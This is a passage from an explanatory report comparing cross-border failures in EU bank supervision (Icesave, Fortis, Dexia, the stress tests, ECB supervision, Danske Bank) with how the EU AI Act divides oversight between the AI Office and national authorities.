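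On 8 October the British government froze Landsbanki's assets under the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. At first the order also covered funds related to Landsbanki held by the FME and Iceland's central bank. The government lifted the order in June 2009. The report on the Government of Iceland's website criticises the British Treasury for putting Landsbanki on the same list as al-Qaeda and the Taliban, although the FSA's notice of 3 October already prevented transfers out of Britain. The British parliament's Treasury Committee thought the order had made the British government an active participant in Iceland's turmoil. The Government of Iceland (2009) stressed this view in letters to nearly 1,400 members of both houses.

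Without waiting for Iceland to pay, the British government compensated retail savers in full and the Dutch government paid up to €100,000 per depositor. Both then filed claims with Iceland's guarantee fund. When one bank fails, the surviving banks are supposed to refill such a fund, but by March 2009, 93% of Iceland's commercial banking sector had failed.

### The judgment of 2013

The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein follow the single-market rules, sued Iceland for failing to ensure that Icesave savers received the minimum compensation in time. The European Commission supported the claim. The EFTA Court dismissed the claim entirely on 28 January 2013 (case E-16/11).

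The judges held that the directive on deposit guarantees obliged Iceland to set up and supervise a guarantee scheme, but not to pay when a systemic crisis overwhelmed it. They believed the legislators had mainly been thinking of the failure of single banks. They noted that even the Commission's post-crisis 2010 study of larger guarantee funds covered nothing bigger than the failure of a bank with 7.25% of eligible deposits.

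The Surveillance Authority also argued that Iceland had discriminated by protecting only its domestic savers. The judges agreed that domestic and foreign savers had been in a comparable situation when the FME moved the Icelandic deposits. But the guarantee fund had taken no part in that transfer, so it had not treated anyone unequally. In addition, the Surveillance Authority had asked only for the minimum payment, not for the same transfer that Icelandic savers received. The judgment therefore does not establish that a home state may always protect its own residents first.

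The court also applied the directive as it stood in 2008. A 2009 amendment requires states to ensure cover of €50,000, rising to €100,000 from the end of 2010, but the court left open whether that duty would apply however large the crisis. In 2008, the passport system depended on a guarantee to savers that nobody was obliged to honour if enough banks failed at once.

### Fortis: four days from joint rescue to break-up

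Iceland's small size could explain Icesave, but size does not explain Fortis. The BIS report calls the Icelandic banks "too big" for their home authorities to supervise effectively or to rescue. Belgium and the Netherlands are much larger than Iceland, and their supervisors had shared information for years.

Fortis sold banking services and insurance in the three Benelux countries and was important to the financial system of each. Belgium's financial regulator, the CBFA, led the supervision of the group. In 2007 Fortis joined two other banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and in 2008 it struggled to finance its part of the purchase. In the last week of September its share price plunged and institutional clients withdrew large deposits. Other banks stopped giving it overnight loans, so it had to borrow from Belgium's central bank.

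Officials from Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the ECB held emergency talks over the weekend of 27–29 September, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*. The governments then announced they would invest €11.2 billion. Each was to take 49% of the Fortis business in its own country, as East & Partners' *Fortis saved by Benelux nations* (2008) reported. Belgium's share of €4.7 billion went into Fortis Bank Belgium, which also held the group's main banking businesses in the Netherlands and Luxembourg, according to *Belgium* (2024), a Yale case study. Belgian public money was therefore also supporting a Dutch bank.

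The announcement did not stop the withdrawals. Four days later, on 3 October, the Dutch government said it would buy the Dutch parts of the group, including its bank, insurance companies and stake in ABN AMRO. Belgium then raised its holding in the Belgian bank to 99% and agreed to sell 75% of the bank to the French bank BNP Paribas. In December a Brussels court suspended that sale because Fortis's shareholders had not approved it. The shareholders initially rejected it, and the parties did not complete a renegotiated sale until 12 May 2009.

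The BIS report found that the Dutch and Belgian supervisors assessed the same situation differently and disagreed about how urgent it was. Better information-sharing would not have solved that problem, because each supervisor judged the facts from its own country's position.

Governments could support a troubled cross-border bank jointly instead of breaking it up, as they did with Dexia that autumn. Dexia's main business was in Belgium, France and Luxembourg. On 9 October the three governments agreed to guarantee its borrowing together, with Belgium covering 60.5%, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%. These shares roughly matched the stakes in Dexia held by each country's investors and public bodies. Public bodies had held large stakes before the crisis, which gave the governments a way to divide the risk and a reason to keep the bank whole.

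### Why the agreements did not hold

EU authorities had tried to prepare for such cases with a 2008 memorandum of understanding, which set out two principles for sharing the cost of a cross-border rescue. A country's share should reflect how badly the crisis affected its economy and how much of the supervision had been its responsibility. The memorandum contained no percentages, and nobody could enforce it. The two principles can also conflict. If a poorly supervised bank does most of its damage abroad, the first principle puts the cost on the host country and the second puts it on the home country.

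Cooperation of this kind works as long as national authorities have little to lose. A supervisor can send its neighbours quarterly figures without upsetting anyone at home. But when a bank needs public money, a finance minister has to explain to parliament why taxpayers should cover losses in another country. The BIS report concluded that national authorities will usually try to minimise losses for the people they answer to. The Dutch purchase, Iceland's protection of domestic deposits and Britain's freezing order all fit that description, though authorities could have taken each step in good faith.

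National interests can also make supervisors secretive before a crisis. If a home supervisor admits that its bank is weak, host authorities have a reason to freeze the bank's local assets, which could make the bank fail. The home supervisor is therefore safer saying nothing, and the host authorities find out too late.

The Treasury Committee concluded that banks may be "global in life" but are "national in death", Risk.net reported in *'FSA failed dreadfully' says Treasury Committee*. The committee wanted global banks to run their national businesses as separate subsidiaries supervised by the host country. That would have given the FSA control over Icesave. But subsidiaries protect the host country better than they protect the bank as a whole. Fortis already had subsidiaries in all three countries, and they made the bank easier to divide.

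### The de Larosière report

In February 2009 a group of experts led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, reported to the European Commission on the financial crisis. The *de Larosière report* did not count supervision among the main causes of the crisis, but it found "real and important supervisory failures". Too often, supervisors had not told each other frankly and early about weaknesses in their banks. Their powers also differed widely. For example, only ten of the national insurance supervisors could approve insurers' internal risk models, and two could not grant licences.

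The group particularly criticized how little a host authority could do about a poor home supervisor. Three committees of national supervisors, for banking, securities and insurance, were supposed to coordinate supervision across the EU, but they had small budgets and could only advise the Commission. During the crisis, they could not agree on and carry out common decisions about short-selling (bets that a share price will fall) or money-market funds. Their system for reviewing one another's work had barely started and was ineffective.

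For cases like Icesave, the group proposed giving host authorities the right to ask whether the home country's guarantee fund could protect local savers, and to curb a branch's growth at the outset if they did not get sufficient assurance. In Britain, that would have meant acting in 2006 or 2007, while Icesave still looked like a success.

Its main proposal was to turn the committees into the three European authorities that the EU set up in 2011. The group wanted them to settle disputes between home and host supervisors with binding decisions. If the supervisors could not agree, the authority itself could raise a bank's capital requirement or withdraw its licence. It could also rule that a national supervisor was doing its job badly, fine it for not responding and, in exceptional cases, temporarily take over its duties. The group warned that without such a mechanism, countries might restrict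 branches of firms whose supervisors they distrusted, splitting up the single market.

Under the group's plan, national supervisors would keep the day-to-day work. The group rejected making the ECB a bank supervisor, a change the EU adopted a few years later. It did not support a common European deposit guarantee fund, and it asked only for more detailed criteria on the cost of rescues in the memorandum. Its plan therefore dealt more thoroughly with disagreements between supervisors than with the conflict between taxpayers that had helped to split Fortis.

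### The country where an AI system causes harm

The AI Act can also separate the supervisor from the country that suffers the harm. When a company builds a system on its own model, the AI Office resembles the home supervisor, and the national authority in a country where people use the system resembles the host supervisor. Article 75, as amended in 2026, determines what that national authority finds out and what it can do.

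Suppose an American developer with a legal representative in Ireland sells a credit-scoring system built on its own model, and the system wrongly rejects thousands of applicants in France. The provider of a high-risk system normally reports a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Under Article 75(1a), this developer reports to the AI Office instead. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is situated, here Ireland, but the paragraph does not require it to inform France.

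The French authority could still learn of the incident from a bank's report or an applicant's complaint. The gap is wider for systems that people use privately, because no bank or employer then has a duty to report. The AI Office's other notices also mostly go to the authority in the country of the company or its representative. The Office sends that authority a copy of its information requests and informs it before an inspection. This is an odd choice, because the Irish authority does not supervise the developer for this system, and there may be no affected applicants in Ireland.

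If the French authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act under Article 75(2a). It must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions concerned. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it goes ahead, it must keep the national authority informed of major developments and the outcome. An authority with weaker evidence can ask for an assessment under Article 75a, which sets no deadline for an answer.

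A right to a reasoned answer is an improvement on 2008, when host supervisors had no effective way to challenge the home supervisor. But a four-month deadline would have been of little use then. If the Dutch central bank had requested an answer on the day Icesave opened in the Netherlands, it would have been due one week before the website stopped working. A biased credit-scoring system usually does its damage more slowly than a bank run, so four months may be tolerable in that case, but it would be far too long for a system that was helping criminals to defraud people.

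Article 75(1d) requires the AI Office to notify the authority responsible for a national market before restricting a system or withdrawing it from that market. The authority cannot veto the decision, but it gets a chance to prepare. A financial supervisor could find out which banks rely on the scoring system and whether they can process loans without it.

National authorities have less power to act on their own than the FSA had on 3 October 2008, when it could in effect freeze the London branch's assets. Only the AI Office has competence over the developer, so the French authority cannot order the developer to withdraw the system under the AI Act, even in an emergency. It can still act against a French bank that uses the system, but it has no such option when people use the system privately. The French authority would have more power if a small software firm had built the system on another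 company's model, because the authority would then receive the incident report and could itself restrict the system in France.

The AI Act mostly avoids the conflict that divided governments over Fortis, because it does not ask any state to rescue an AI company with public money. The AI Office also works for the whole EU, so it has less reason than the FME had to put one country's residents first. It could still end up too small for the companies it supervises, as the FME was. The amended Act requires that the Office receive adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget procedure. It also lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

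A country where harm occurs is thus less likely than Britain in 2008 to face a supervisor with opposing interests, but it has less protection against one that is slow or mistaken. De Larosière's group wanted binding mediation between home and host supervisors, but there is no equivalent between a national authority and the AI Office. A government could try to go to the EU's Court of Justice, but that would probably take much longer than four months.

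Paech, who teaches at the LSE, recommends that countries attach conditions to market access, which would give them some influence over companies outside their jurisdiction. For systems built on a provider's own model, the AI Act gives that influence to the AI Office rather than to individual countries. The Office could at least reduce the information gap without a change in the law, since Article 75 does not stop it from also sending incident reports to the countries where the incidents happened.

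## Failed stress tests and the move to direct supervision by the ECB

The bank failures of 2008 left investors wondering which European bank would fail next, and EU officials tried to reassure them with stress tests. A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Supervisors compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A bank with €8 of capital for every €100 of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 8%. If the imagined recession uses up €3 of that capital, the ratio falls to about 5%.

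In both 2010 and 2011, banks passed the EU-wide stress test and needed a rescue within months. The scenarios left out some obvious dangers, and the European body that published the results had little means of checking them. Governments eventually responded by having the ECB supervise banks directly.

### The Irish banks pass, July 2010

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), one of the three weak committees that de Larosière's group wanted to replace, coordinated the 2010 test. The test covered 91 banks with about 65% of the EU's banking assets. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) describes the procedure. The ECB and the Commission helped write the economic scenarios. Most large cross-border banks ran them through their own models, while simpler banks used loss estimates from the ECB. National supervisors were responsible for their own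 banks' tests. The CEBS secretariat then compared the figures across countries and questioned the national authorities about them.

In the adverse scenario, the EU economy stagnated in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011. This was milder than the 4.2% contraction the banks had just been through in 2009, although a second recession would have hit them when they were already weak. The test did not cover the risk that banks might run out of cash, and it assumed that no government would default.

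To pass, a bank needed a capital ratio of 6% at the end of the scenario, compared with a legal minimum of 4%. Seven banks failed, and together they were €3.5 billion short. According to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*, analysts had estimated that the shortfall could be as high as €90 billion, and the much smaller result raised fears that the test was too soft.

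Bank of Ireland passed with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks (AIB) with €352 million. AIB's result was odd. Its *CEBS Stress Test* (2010) lists €8.5 billion of starting capital. In the adverse scenario, the bank would have earned €0.9 billion over two years and lost €9.8 billion on its loans, enough to wipe out that capital before tax and other adjustments. Yet AIB reported that it would still have €5.3 billion.

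Most of the difference was probably capital that AIB had not yet raised. In March 2010 the Irish regulator had ordered it to raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year, and it passed the European test on the assumption that it would, The Irish Times reported in *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut*. AIB also assumed that its risk-weighted assets would shrink by about two-fifths, which raised its capital ratio.

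Ireland asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund for help on 21 November 2010. By the end of that month, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland were waiting for bailouts, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010). On 31 March 2011, the Central Bank of Ireland published the results of its own new test, which put the capital needs of four banks at €24 billion (*Capital and Liquidity Results Published for Banking Sector*, 2011). AIB needed €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion, according to Ireland's Department of Finance (2011).

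These figures are not directly comparable with the European results because the Irish test set a higher standard. Patrick Honohan, governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, explained that markets distrusted the banks so much that they had to hold more capital than they would otherwise need. Even so, the stricter standard is unlikely to explain the whole gap between a surplus of €352 million and a need for €13.3 billion.

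### Dexia passes, July 2011

The EBA replaced CEBS in January 2011 and ran a tougher test. It counted only the highest-quality capital, known as core tier 1, and set the pass mark at 5%. It also published much more about what each bank owned.

As before, banks calculated their own results, national supervisors checked them, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) compared what the supervisors sent. The EBA returned figures that looked inconsistent, and after three rounds some results had changed materially. But it acknowledged in its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) that it had relied on banks and national authorities to judge the quality of the banks' assets, and it disclaimed responsibility for errors in the underlying data.

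On 15 July 2011 the EBA published stress test results for 90 banks. Another bank had taken part but refused to let its results be published. Based on their figures for the end of 2010, 20 banks would have failed. But the EBA also let banks count capital they raised by the end of April 2011, which came to about €50 billion. With that capital included, eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion.

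Dexia, which Belgium, France and Luxembourg had propped up in 2008, did very well in the 2011 stress test. Its capital ratio was 12.1% at the end of 2010 and fell only to 10.4% in the adverse scenario, according to the European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario*. On 10 October 2011, less than three months after the results came out, the same three governments agreed to restructure Dexia and guarantee up to €90 billion of its financing. Belgium paid €4 billion for the Belgian part of the bank, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*.

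Dexia had financed long-term loans, many of them to local governments, with short-term borrowing. A good capital ratio was little help when other banks and investors stopped renewing that borrowing, a risk the EBA had not tested for.

A Commission spokesperson defended the test by arguing that the market for government debt had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). A stress test is not a forecast, but government debt was the most obvious danger to European banks in 2011, and the EBA's test treated it mildly. For bonds with the lowest rating short of default, the EBA assumed a 36% chance of default and a 40% loss if it happened, so banks had to allow for a loss of about 15% (0.36 × 0.40). In March 2012 private investors gave up more than half of the face value of their Greek bonds.

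The EBA noted that its scenario was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. An EU agency could hardly have published a scenario in which that commitment failed, even though it would have been useful to the banks' creditors.

### Fifteen reviewers for 91 banks

The European Court of Auditors' *European banking supervision taking shape* (2014) examined why the 2011 stress test results were unreliable. The auditors found that the EBA had reviewed the data for 91 banks with five of its own staff and ten experts on loan from national authorities. The whole exercise took four months. The EBA had not set the scenarios or calculated the results, and it had no direct access to the banks, so it could not check loan files to see whether borrowers were still paying.

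The 2011 stress test started from the banks' valuations of their assets. Bankia, a large Spanish mortgage lender, passed with a capital ratio of 5.4% under stress. In May 2012 Spain nationalised it, and Bankia corrected its 2011 result from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion. SNS Bank's ratio had stayed at 7% under stress, but the Dutch government nationalised it in 2013 after losses on property. Slovenia's two largest banks had shown no shortfall in 2011, but after a review of their loans in 2013 the government had to give them €2.4 billion.

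The EBA was also weak in its everyday work. The national supervisors on its board were legally required to act in the interest of the whole Union, but at a meeting in February 2013 the auditors saw most of them state national positions. At the time of the audit, no national supervisor had asked the EBA for binding mediation, and some did not want to take disputes to it at all. Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible for financial services, broadly accepted the findings.

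The tests did lead banks to raise capital in order to pass, and investors used the published data for their own calculations. After Dexia, the EBA required banks to reach a core tier 1 ratio of 9% by June 2012, and the exercise added more than €200 billion to their capital position. The auditors thought this had helped to restore confidence. They also pointed out that the United States had arranged public support for weak banks before it tested them, whereas in Europe each government had to find the money afterwards. A supervisor who expects its own government to pay for a bad result has a reason to test less strictly.

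More staff and data have not removed every problem. In 2019 the auditors criticised a later EBA test because its imagined recession was harsher for several large economies that had done well in the previous crisis than for the countries that had suffered most, according to City A.M.'s *European banking stress tests too soft, auditor group warns*.

### What the ECB took over in 2014

By the summer of 2012, Spain and Cyprus had also asked for financial assistance. Euro-area leaders agreed that a common rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, could put money directly into banks, but only once there was a single supervisor. Governments did not want to rely on other countries' supervisors when they might have to pay for those countries' banks. The Commission proposed the Single Supervisory Mechanism in September 2012, and the ECB began supervising banks under it on 4 November 2014.

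Before it started supervising banks directly, the ECB examined 130 of them in a way the EBA could not have in 2011. Teams reviewed samples of loan files, checked the value of collateral and corrected the banks' figures before using them in a stress test. In October 2014 the ECB reported that the banks had overstated their assets by €48 billion and that 25 of them had a capital shortfall, €25 billion in total. About half of those 25 had raised enough capital during the year to cover their shortfalls.

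Since then, a joint supervisory team has followed each large bank throughout the year. The Bundesbank's *Cooperation in the Single Supervisory Mechanism* explains that these teams combine staff from the ECB and the national authorities. An ECB official leads the team, which studies the bank's reports, meets its managers and each year proposes how much capital the bank should hold beyond the legal minimum. Separate teams carry out longer inspections on the bank's premises. The ECB's Supervisory Board, which includes the national supervisors, prepares the formal decisions, and the ECB's Governing Council can object to them.

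By default a bank is "less significant" and stays with its national supervisor. It becomes "significant", and moves to the ECB, if it meets any one of several tests, which Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* and Bundesbank's *Single Supervisory Mechanism* list:

- The bank has total assets of more than €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion.
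- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.
- It has subsidiaries in more than one participating country, and its cross-border assets or liabilities exceed 20% of the total.
- It has requested or received assistance from one of the euro area's rescue funds.

The tests based on GDP and national rank allow for differences between countries, since a bank with €6 billion of assets would be minor in Germany but could do great damage in Malta if it failed. In March 2023 the ECB directly supervised 111 banks, which held almost 82% of the banking assets in the participating countries, according to the ECB's *Single Supervisory Mechanism*. A bank returns to national supervision only after three consecutive years in which it meets none of the tests, so it cannot switch supervisors by shrinking for a few months.

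The ECB can take over direct supervision of a bank that meets none of the criteria for significance if it considers this necessary to apply high standards consistently (ECB, 2018). This gives national authorities a reason to keep up their standards, since they could otherwise lose supervision of a bank to the ECB.

### The L-Bank case

L-Bank, the development bank of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, tried to avoid direct supervision by the ECB. Its assets were well over the €30 billion threshold for classifying a bank as significant, but the ECB's rules allow an exception when "particular circumstances" make that classification inappropriate. L-Bank had a public owner, a state guarantee and a low-risk business, and it argued that German authorities could supervise such a safe bank perfectly well.

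The General Court rejected this in 2017, and the Court of Justice dismissed L-Bank's appeal on 8 May 2019 (case C-450/17 P). To qualify for the exception, a bank had to show that direct ECB supervision was unsuitable for achieving the aims of the law. Showing that a national authority could supervise it equally well was not enough. The judges also held that EU legislators had given the ECB exclusive competence for the supervisory tasks in the law. On this view, national authorities supervise smaller banks as part of a European system that the ECB oversees, and the ECB does not have to justify each intervention.

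A few weeks after the judgment, an amendment to EU banking law exempted several German development banks, and L-Bank left the ECB's supervision after all. The courts had refused to question the €30 billion threshold, but legislators could still decide that it covered the wrong kind of bank.

### Was the ECB stricter?

Banks under the ECB differ from those that stayed with national supervisors, above all in size, so a simple comparison of the two groups is weak evidence of the effect of ECB supervision. Economists have therefore looked at firms that borrow from both kinds of bank. If two banks lend to the same firm and only one has moved to the ECB, differences between borrowers cannot explain why the banks start to treat their loans to that firm differently.

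Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig took this approach with German data in *Supranational Supervision*. After the change, banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against loans to the same firm than banks under the local supervisor. The economists found that local supervisors had treated larger banks more leniently, and that the ECB removed this advantage. But the banks' risk estimates also became less informative, which suggests that some local knowledge was lost. Particularly risky lending moved to smaller banks, outside the ECB's direct supervision. Firms that depended on ECB-supervised banks invested less and employed fewer people.

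Carlo Altavilla, Miguel Boucinha, José-Luis Peydró and Frank Smets (2020) covered more of Europe in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, which draws on 15 national credit registers. Under central supervision, banks lent less to very risky firms and more to firms without overdue loans. The effect was stronger in countries that the debt crisis had hit hard. Three of the four economists worked at the ECB, whose supervision they were assessing, though their method is similar to that of the German study.

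The two studies differ on why central supervision was stricter. The German evidence points to incentives, since national supervisors had gone easy on their largest banks. Altavilla and his colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the number and quality of the supervisors available to the ECB. If incentives are the main reason, copying the arrangement by moving power to a European body should help by itself, but if staff are, a European body with too few people may be no stricter than the authorities it replaces. Neither study can show whether the ECB has prevented bank failures, because there have been few large ones to compare since 2014.

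The Court of Auditors has been less impressed. In a 2016 report it called the new system a good start but found that the ECB had set its initial staff numbers without a detailed analysis of the work and relied heavily on national authorities to lead and staff inspections. In 2023, after examining a sample of ten banks, the auditors found that the ECB had stepped up its efforts to deal with bad loans, which had fallen a great deal since 2014 at the banks it supervised. But the ECB had not raised capital requirements in proportion to the banks' risks, and it had been slow to use tougher measures when weaknesses persisted.

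These findings are consistent with the economists' results, since the ECB could well be stricter than its predecessors and still too patient. The economists compared the ECB with national supervisors, while the auditors compared it with what its powers allowed.

### Two banks in Veneto

Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, two medium-sized banks in north-eastern Italy, were among the 25 with a shortfall in 2014. In 2015 ECB inspectors found that the Vicenza bank had lent customers money to buy its own shares. Such capital is largely fictional, because if the bank gets into trouble, the shares lose value and the customers may not repay the loans. An Italian rescue fund put about €2.5 billion into the two banks in 2016, but they kept losing money and depositors.

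On 23 June 2017 the ECB declared that both banks were failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency set up to wind down large banks without a taxpayer bailout, then had to decide whether to act. It concluded that European action was not in the public interest, because the banks' failure was unlikely to harm financial stability significantly. Italy therefore handled the case under its national insolvency law.

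Two days later, the Italian government put the banks into liquidation and sold their healthy business to Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, for €1. The government provided about €4.8 billion in cash and guarantees of up to €12 billion. Shareholders and holders of the riskier bonds lost their money, though small investors received some compensation. Ordinary bondholders lost nothing. The Commission approved the aid because liquidation without it would probably have damaged the regional economy.

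Two EU institutions had thus judged the importance of the same banks by different standards within a weekend. Earlier that month, the Single Resolution Board had used the European procedure for Banco Popular in Spain and sold it overnight without public money. Italian taxpayers paid because the ECB's powers ended once it had declared the banks to be failing. The EU had centralised that decision more fully than the steps that followed, many of which still depended on national law and a national budget.

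### Cost and local knowledge

Banks pay for the ECB's supervision through annual fees. The ECB charged them €690.0 million for 2025, up from €680.6 million for 2024, and attributed the rise to the 2025 stress tests, its new duties on banks' digital resilience, and IT spending. For 2026 it estimates costs of €677.0 million for significant banks and €29.7 million for the others. Significant banks share 10% of their total equally, with a reduction for the smallest, and divide the rest according to each bank's size and risk.

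Bankers complain that they also pay national supervisors, who still do part of the work, and that two layers of staff ask similar questions. Some duplication is hard to avoid with joint teams. But the fees are small compared with what they cover. The significant banks have more than €25 trillion of assets and pay less than three cents a year for every €1,000. Italy spent about seven years' worth of fees in cash on the Veneto banks alone. Charging fees also means the ECB does not have to compete with farm subsidies and research for money from the EU budget.

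The objection about local knowledge is more serious. Someone who has followed banks in Veneto for twenty years may know which local businesses are struggling and which families sit on several boards, while an official in Frankfurt mostly sees standardised reports. The usual reply is that the joint teams include national staff, and that the smaller banks, where such knowledge matters most, stay with national supervisors. This reply is reasonable, but these arrangements did not prevent the loss of information that Haselmann and his colleagues measured. Relying on national staff also leaves the ECB dependent on people whose careers are in the national authorities.

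A supervisor's local acquaintances can reveal what is really going on, but loyalty to them may make it harder for the supervisor to act on that knowledge. The German study suggests that Europe gained more equal treatment but lost some information. Whether that was a good trade probably varies from country to country.

### €30 billion and 10^25 operations

The AI Act also places the largest models under closer supervision. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act relies mainly on a threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation, but the Commission can also designate models below it.

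Engineers can estimate training computation as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data. Meta trained two versions of its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens each. By this estimate, training the larger one took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, and training the smaller one took about 6 × 10^24, which is below it.

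| | Significant bank | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | Assets above €30 billion | Training computation above 10^25 operations |
| Other ways in | Share of GDP, national rank, cross-border business, rescue funds, ECB decision | Commission designation |
| Source of the figure | The bank's regular, audited reports | The provider's own calculation and notification |
| Way out | Three years without meeting any test, or particular circumstances | Arguments against classification; a designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months |
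| Effect | The ECB becomes the direct supervisor | The provider has additional duties |

The most important difference is in the last row. The €30 billion threshold determines who supervises a bank, while most of the rules are the same on both sides. The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models, so the 10^25 threshold determines the provider's duties. If a model is above it, the provider must test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A provider whose model is just below the threshold avoids these duties unless the Commission designates the model, so it has more to gain from staying below the threshold than a bank does.

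A bank's assets measure how much money is at stake if it fails, but not how likely it is to fail, which was L-Bank's complaint, or how it finances itself, which was Dexia's problem. Training computation measures the effort that went into a model, not how many people use it or what they use it for. It also leaves out the computation a model uses when answering, and recent models have become much more capable by using more of it on each question. Smaller models also keep becoming more capable, as Novelli and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

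The threshold also covers too many models. It identified the frontier in 2023, but it now includes models that are far behind it. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the threshold by the middle of 2025, and the largest training runs have kept growing severalfold each year. The Commission can adjust the threshold by delegated act, which is faster than amending the law. It did not propose a new figure in the Digital Omnibus, and the AI Act's presumption still starts at 10^25.

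Because any single figure has weaknesses, banking law uses several, each of which is enough by itself. Annex XIII of the AI Act also lists further criteria, including the size of the training data, test results and the number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But these criteria only guide the Commission's decisions on designation, and none of them brings a model in automatically. An automatic test based on use would be closer to the rule about a country's three most significant banks, because it would catch a modest model on which much of the economy depends.

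The provider also does the first round of testing itself, much as the banks did in 2011. It chooses many of the tests, runs them and reports the results. But the AI Office is in a better position than the EBA was, because Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers would make a difference only if the AI Office tested some models whose reports look fine, as Dexia's did.

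## Danske Bank: when national supervisors judge one another

When EU governments gave the ECB direct supervision of the largest banks, they expressly left national authorities responsible for checking that banks do not help criminals launder money. If a national authority neglected this task, the EBA could open a procedure against it, but the heads of the other national supervisors decided the outcome. They faced such a decision in 2019, after a scandal at Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark.

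### €200 billion through one branch

In 2007 Danske bought Finland's Sampo Bank, including its small Estonian bank, which Danske turned into a branch the following year. The Estonian bank had long served customers living in Russia and other former Soviet states. Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which Danske's board commissioned, counted about 10,000 of these non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015. Around €200 billion passed through their accounts, roughly ten times Estonia's annual GDP.

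The lawyers had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who showed the most warning signs, and found the vast majority suspicious. They had not checked every payment, but expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious. Press reports often go further and call the whole sum suspicious. A suspicious payment is not proof of a crime, because a bank rarely knows where the money originally came from.

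The branch had its own IT system. In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move its Baltic business onto the group's system because of the cost, so the group's monitoring of customers and payments never covered the branch. Many customer files were in Estonian or Russian, which few people in Copenhagen could read.

Bruun & Hjejle also advised Danske on other matters and did not present the inquiry as fully independent. The firm cleared the board, the chairman and the chief executive of breaching their legal duties to the bank. Its account of the missed warnings is more credible than those conclusions, because it embarrasses the bank and largely agrees with what the supervisors have published.

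### Where the warnings stopped

Under the EU's money-laundering directives, the host authority checks a branch's defences against money laundering. So the Estonian supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, inspected Danske's Estonian branch, while the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority (FSA) supervised the group and its management. With Icesave, by contrast, the home authority had been responsible for the whole bank.

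Russia's central bank warned the Danish FSA as early as 2007 that it suspected customers of the Estonian bank of tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly". According to its report on its own conduct (Danish FSA, 2019), the Danish FSA then questioned Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor, who both said there was no problem, and passed this answer on to Estonia. The Estonian supervisor had found weaknesses in a 2007 inspection and ordered improvements. It inspected again in 2009 and was satisfied.

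In 2012 the Estonian supervisor told the Danish FSA that it was worried about the number of non-resident customers at Danske. The Danish FSA asked Danske about them, found the first answer unsatisfactory and asked again. The bank sent a detailed description of its procedures, and the Danish FSA provisionally concluded from this that the controls were satisfactory. In 2013 the Estonian supervisor wrote again, with a list of suspicious customers that came from Russia's central bank. Danske referred the Danish FSA to the description it had sent the year before. The Estonian supervisor itself looked into the customers on the list and saw no reason for immediate action.

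Each party relied on another's reassurance. The Estonian supervisor had relied partly on information from the branch. The branch then used the minutes of a 2013 meeting with the supervisor to reassure headquarters, and headquarters reassured the Danish FSA. According to the Danish FSA, branch employees were also hiding violations from both headquarters and the Estonian supervisor. Checking customer files might have uncovered this, but even a careful reading of the bank's documents could not have.

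In 2013 a bank that processed dollar payments for Danske's Estonian branch ended the relationship because of the money-laundering risk. Late that year a whistleblower inside the branch alerted headquarters, and in early 2014 the group's internal auditors confirmed that the controls had failed. Danske did not properly investigate the whistleblower's allegations or report them to the authorities. The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch twice in 2014 without the Danish FSA, which had repeatedly offered a joint inspection. The inspections led to orders against the bank. Danske closed the non-resident business in 2015, after the branch had also lost its last bank for dollar payments.

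The two countries' accounts emphasise different facts. Estonia's central bank, Eesti Pank, notes in *Exceptional release of cross border payments made by banks in Estonia* that the Estonian supervisor informed the Danes of its findings in five different years. The Danish FSA replies that the Estonian supervisor could have stopped the violations without Denmark's help. The events of 2015 support the Danish argument, but they do not explain why the Danish FSA took the bank's word for so long on group-level controls, which the FSA itself was responsible for supervising.

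### How the EBA can take action against a supervisor

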